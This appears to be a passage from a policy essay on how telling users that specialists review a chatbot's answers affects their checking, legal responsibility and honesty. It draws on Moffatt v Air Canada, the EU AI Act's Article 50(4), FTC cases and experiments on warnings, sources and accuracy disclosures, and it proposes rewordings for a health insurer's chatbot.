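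Air Canada in *Moffatt* and the lawyers in the other cases were all passing AI output on to people who were entitled to rely on them. This makes the cases consistent, even though the user in *Moffatt* had no need to double-check and the lawyers' offense was failing to do so. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from the same kinds of cases that responsibility depends on how organizations and professionals verify AI output, not merely on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

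### When review removes the label

In the European Union, human review can also determine whether readers learn that AI wrote a text. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires an organization to disclose AI's role in generating or altering text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. This requirement does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

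The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. Some AI systems had until December 2 to comply with Article 50's separate rule on machine-readable marks, but the European Commission (2026) clarified in its July 20 guidelines that this extension did not cover Article 50(4).

This rule doesn't cover the insurer's chatbot, because only one user sees each reply. (A separate part of Article 50 requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI.) It would probably cover an AI-written article about the risks of knee surgery on the insurer's public website, since public health counts as a matter of public interest.

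The guidelines set a fairly high standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, use another AI as the reviewer, or approve the text quickly without engaging with its content. The exemption no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. A specialist who skims a text for tone would not meet this standard, but the insurer could still write "Our specialists review the assistant's answers" under its chat window.

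Proving that a review took place may be harder. Publishers can demonstrate compliance by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, finalized on June 10. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must record who holds editorial responsibility and what staff and procedures they use, but the code does not require them to document individual reviews (European Commission, 2026). A regulator could still notice an implausible workload, such as two editors approving 400 articles between them in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each article.

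The exemption lets publishers drop the AI label without advertising oversight, so readers may see nothing in its place. Publishers should make the responsible person's or company's contact details easy to find, but the guidelines allow them to put these in a website's terms and conditions. The same guidelines say an AI label placed there would not be clear enough, because users often don't read the terms.

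Dropping the label probably makes readers only a little less careful when the review is real. In the British experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, the AI label made an article seem only slightly less accurate, while a competent fact-check could remove many errors. The danger is greater when a publisher wrongly claims the exemption, because its readers get neither the review nor the label. They might even find the text more credible because other articles are labeled, which is known as the implied truth effect. Such a publisher risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

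### Claiming a check that nobody made

Consumer law can also hold companies to their oversight claims. The closest precedent concerns website privacy. In 2014 TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites, settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had promised to recertify sites every year but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances. The promised review resembled institutional oversight more than output review.

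In a later case, the FTC took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" but had not claimed that humans reviewed its output. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any attorneys.

The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A claim can fail this test while being literally true. The insurer's line might do so if specialists read only a small sample of answers, because many members would take it to mean that someone had read theirs. (US health insurers mostly answer to state regulators, who also prohibit misleading statements.)

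Moffatt had to prove reliance and loss, but the FTC can act against a deceptive claim without showing that any particular customer believed it. A regulator would therefore not need to wait for an experiment on whether oversight claims make people check AI outputs less.

### Someone to hold to account

Of the ways oversight claims might shift responsibility, freeing companies from liability has the least support. In *Moffatt*, the company had to answer for its chatbot, and a claim of human review would have given the customer another argument. There is better evidence for a shift in blame. When a human and an AI share a task and something goes wrong, people tend to hold the human more responsible, though this evidence comes only from hypothetical loan teams. No one has yet tested whether users feel less responsible after reading that specialists review the answers.

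Companies can reply that users can hold a human reviewer to account, but not a chatbot. This argument is most convincing when they name the reviewer, as Express does under its AI-generated articles. A reader who finds a mistake then knows whom to contact, and the named editor has a personal reason to read the text properly. The Berlin operators also monitored more carefully when they expected individual feedback.

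But making a lawyer responsible for a filing does not guarantee that the lawyer checks it. In the Pennsylvania case, the local lawyer Jeffrey Goldin had sworn to remain responsible for an out-of-state colleague's filings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, yet eight fake citations reached the judge. In a similar Delaware case, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors anyway, but the judge fined only his two colleagues.

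It therefore matters who is named. If the insurer names the specialist who has 30 seconds per reply, it has decided in advance that blame for an error will fall on someone with little control over it, a "moral crumple zone". An executive who decides how many specialists to employ, and whether the chatbot should answer questions about surgery at all, could address the cause of the error. The EU guidelines come closer to naming the executive, because they require the responsible person or company to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review.

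Either name would be more useful to the member after the bill arrives than before the operation. Naming someone might also make the chatbot's answer seem more trustworthy and less worth checking. The experiments on statements of human review used only the descriptions "a licensed medical doctor" or "a human journalist", so they can't show whether a named person would have this effect.

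## Ways to describe oversight that keep users checking

Individual feedback kept the Berlin operators checking, but an insurer can't grade how well its members check answers. It can only change what it shows them with an answer. Nobody seems to have compared different descriptions of human review to see which keep people checking. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other information about AI, such as warnings, sources and accuracy figures.

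### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A general warning is the easiest thing to add. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one in a randomized trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning did not significantly change how far students followed the chatbot's advice.

People can also become more doubtful of AI in general without resisting a particular false claim. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it. But the false claims the AI had generated influenced their reasoning as much as before.

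Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success, at least at first. Their participants played clinicians who sorted pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colors. Participants then sorted 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows roughly how often people misclassified the kind of picture the AI had got wrong.

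| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
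| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy, though only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. Those who read that 80 percent were correct did not differ significantly from either group. Both statements describe the same accuracy, so the results weakly suggest that companies should report error rates rather than success rates.

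The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning helped much less while the AI was on. Warned participants still made eight times as many errors on the misleading pictures as people who worked without AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped after the AI was turned off, because unwarned participants then did significantly worse than the unaided group and warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is fairly weak.

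Differences between the tasks may explain why this warning sometimes worked and the one for medical students didn't. Anyone who doubted the AI about a tissue picture could look at the cells on the screen next to the recommendation. A student who doubts a diagnosis may have no quick way to find a better one. The students may also have seen ChatGPT's warning so often that they no longer noticed it. Chance probably matters too, since Vicente and Matute got different results from the same warning and nearly the same task.

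Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a reminder to verify AI advice could help with one task and not another. They had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which for some of them ended with the reminder, and answered again.

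On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder kept their own answer 56 percent of the time when the advice would not have helped, compared with 44 percent without it. They also took helpful advice slightly more often. The reminder didn't significantly raise final scores on the logic questions, and it didn't clearly improve how well people judged when to follow advice about the jars. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder, which they call alarm fatigue.

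A general warning also doesn't help users identify which answers to doubt. In the first tissue experiment, people who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22 percent of the time, not far from the true 17 percent. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed many of its wrong answers.

### Putting the source beside the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a reply from an invented chatbot. Some replies included links to three relevant web pages. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, links lowered agreement with it from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. Links raised agreement with correct replies from 67.2 to 73.4 percent, so they did more than make people suspicious.

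Two thirds of people still accepted a wrong answer when they had links to check it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. People were right on 60 percent of the questions where they clicked, compared with 49 percent of those where they had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who click and people who don't.

One drawback of links is that they made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong. Some participants wrote that a reply was more credible simply because it had sources. For someone who never clicks, a link may have much the same effect as a line about specialists.

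The insurer could save users the click by printing the relevant part of the policy under the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, and another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer. A third group saw an AI-written explanation, introduced in the instructions with the words "A different AI will check the answer".

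| What people could consult | Facts accepted as correct | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 33 seconds |
| Explanation from "a different AI" | 86.5% | 25 seconds |

About 70 percent of the facts were correct, but people who thought another AI had checked them accepted far more than that. They caught significantly fewer of the wrong facts than either of the other groups. People given the three paragraphs worked faster than those given the whole article and were not significantly less accurate.

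This study comes close to testing the effect of telling users that somebody has already checked an answer. But the checker was an AI that the researchers had instructed to justify the answer it was given, so it often argued for a wrong one. We can't tell how much of the damage came from how the AI was introduced rather than from its arguments.

People trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the articles or paragraphs, but they put more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. Human review may have a similar effect, so the insurer's line might improve members' opinion of the chatbot even if they have no strong opinion of the specialists.

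Showing extracts might not fix the reply about knee surgery. Irons and colleagues selected paragraphs by matching their words to the AI's answer. The insurer's chatbot left out the need for prior approval, so a search based on its reply might find the clause that covers knee surgery and miss the one about approval. The insurer would do better to show the approval rules whenever someone asks about an operation, whatever the chatbot replies.

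### Where a system fails, and how often

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to go wrong. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three areas. Evidence of this kind is still limited. None of the studies in the review compared risky subjects with safer ones, so we don't know whether members would, without being prompted, take more care with answers about surgery than with answers about office hours.

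The insurer can base such a description on its specialists' corrections, which record the chatbot's errors. Telling members what kinds of mistakes the chatbot tends to make may be more useful than telling them that the specialists exist.

A company could also disclose measured quality. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was honest in five transcripts, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and some participants learned its score first. Those who didn't learn it expected about three correct guesses, whichever AI they had.

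With the worst AI, uninformed people switched to its guess in 22 percent of cases and ended up five percentage points less accurate than they had been alone. Informed people switched in 14 percent of cases and lost no accuracy. Disclosure kept people from making their own guesses worse, but it didn't leave them more accurate than the uninformed group. Final accuracy was 25 percent for informed people and 26 percent for the others, because the informed group had started from a lower level.

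Disclosure made little difference with the best AI, whose score matched what people expected, and both groups gained about ten points. Publishing a catch rate should therefore matter most if members overestimate the specialists. Overestimating them also let through the most errors in the calculations of net harm.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied quality labels in a simulated market. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each one, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Some participants saw a label with each system's accuracy in testing, but a third of the bad systems also had high test scores.

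The labels did not significantly change how often people handed over a decision, but they helped people choose a better system. When three of the ten systems were bad, people with labels got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. When six were bad the gain was 0.8, and when nine were bad it was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of this decline occurs because, with nine bad systems, three of the four with a high score are bad.

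If an insurer measured its catch rate only on easy questions, the figure would mislead members in the same way. Members also have only one chatbot, so they can't use the figure to choose a better one, but it could still help them decide whether to phone.

### Three rewrites of the insurer's line

The insurer's line currently reads "Our specialists review the assistant's answers." Each version below adds something a member could use. These are untested proposals, and the figures are invented.

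| What the line adds | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Which answers specialists review, and when | "No specialist has read this answer. Our specialists read 1 answer in 50, usually the next day." |
| The specialists' catch rate | "Our specialists miss half of the errors in the answers they read. About 1 in 10 of the answers you see is wrong." |
| What the member must still check | "The assistant often leaves out prior-approval rules. Before you book an operation, check the approval list in your plan or call us." |

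Saying which answers specialists review corrects the most likely misreading of the original wording, that somebody has read the reply on the screen. The detailed news notice was similarly specific about what a journalist had done, and it did not visibly reduce how often readers checked sources. But "usually the next day" could encourage members to wait for a correction, so the insurer should include it only if it contacts people about mistakes. If a specialist has already compared an answer with the member's plan, the line could say so, and the member could reasonably check that answer less.

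A catch rate is hard to report fairly. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers, and specialists read one answer in 50 and catch half of the errors they see. They read 20 of the wrong answers and correct ten, which leaves 990. "Our specialists catch half of the errors they see" would be true but would give members almost no idea of their risk. The proposed wording therefore also gives the share of answers that are still wrong. It counts errors instead of successes, which the tissue experiment weakly supports. Even then, an average error rate that includes questions about office hours may greatly understate the risk for questions about surgery.

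Companies also have a reason to publish only flattering figures. Blanchard and colleagues cite the security company Evolv, which settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 over an AI weapons scanner that failed to detect handguns. They say Evolv removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. An outside auditor who plants errors in the specialists' queue and publishes the result would be more credible than the company. This would be a form of institutional oversight that does help members judge an answer.

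Of the three approaches, naming what the member must check has the most support, because it tells the member where the system fails and what to do about it. The warning can also be limited to questions about treatment, which may slow down alarm fatigue. This approach seems the most likely to get the member with the knee operation to open the policy document.

An insurer that knows its chatbot leaves out approval rules should fix the chatbot and use the warning only for faults it can't yet fix. The warning also carries two risks. Members might check the approval list and assume the rest of the answer is right, much as readers assumed that headlines without a warning were true. The insurer might also use the warning in its own defense. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page, and its argument would have been stronger if it had told customers to look there.

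Researchers could add all three versions to the missing experiment on oversight claims, though each would need several hundred more participants. They should also count how often people reject correct answers, because a member who puts off an operation after a warning about a correct answer is also worse off. All three measures that Bo and colleagues tested reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but some also led people to ignore good advice.

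### The case for saying nothing

The insurer could keep its specialists and delete the line. Probably no more errors would get through than with the current wording, which gives members nothing to act on.

Saying nothing about review may not be better than the rewrites. Members who read nothing about it may still hope that humans are watching, as Steven Adler suspects ChatGPT users do. If a member assumes that a specialist reads every reply, deleting the insurer's line would not make them more careful, but telling them "No specialist has read this answer" might.

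Hiding the specialists' review to keep members on their guard is also a problem of honesty, because it manages their behavior by withholding something they could use. This is true even though silence is not a lie and companies leave most of their quality control unmentioned. Members might spend an hour on the phone confirming an answer that a specialist had already compared with their plan. They also wouldn't be told that employees read their health questions, and people who ask about an operation have good reason to want to know who will see the question.

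Researchers have not established how much people want to be told about oversight of a chatbot. Americans in the Trusting News survey took comfort in journalists' oversight, which suggests that some people want to know, but that comfort may be what makes people less careful. An insurer can respect the wish to know without putting a reassuring sentence beside every answer. If a member asks whether a person has read a reply, the chatbot should answer truthfully, and the company's rules for it would have to make that possible.

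The best argument for describing oversight publicly is that outsiders can then hold a company to what it has said. An insurer can lay off half the specialists who check its AI's answers without breaking a promise if it has never mentioned them. But if it has published how many answers they read and how many errors they miss, regulators and journalists can check those figures against the facts.

Publishing performance data can also improve performance. Erlei and colleagues review research in which restaurants improved their practices after authorities made hygiene grades prominent. Public report cards in health care also changed what providers did, but they led to risk selection, in which providers favor patients who are likely to do well. An insurer with a public catch rate could similarly game it by sending its specialists the easiest questions. When disclosure is voluntary, makers of healthy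 foods tend to publish nutritional information while makers of unhealthy ones often don't, so regulators might have to require insurers to publish catch rates before the worst ones revealed theirs.

The insurer could provide all of this accountability without putting the sentence under the chat window. It could publish the details of its review on a separate page, have an auditor confirm them, and state there that employees may read conversations. The chat window could link to that page and show information that helps members with the answer on the screen. Most members would never follow the link, but regulators could. The member asking about knee surgery would see that no specialist has read the reply and that the operation may need approval.
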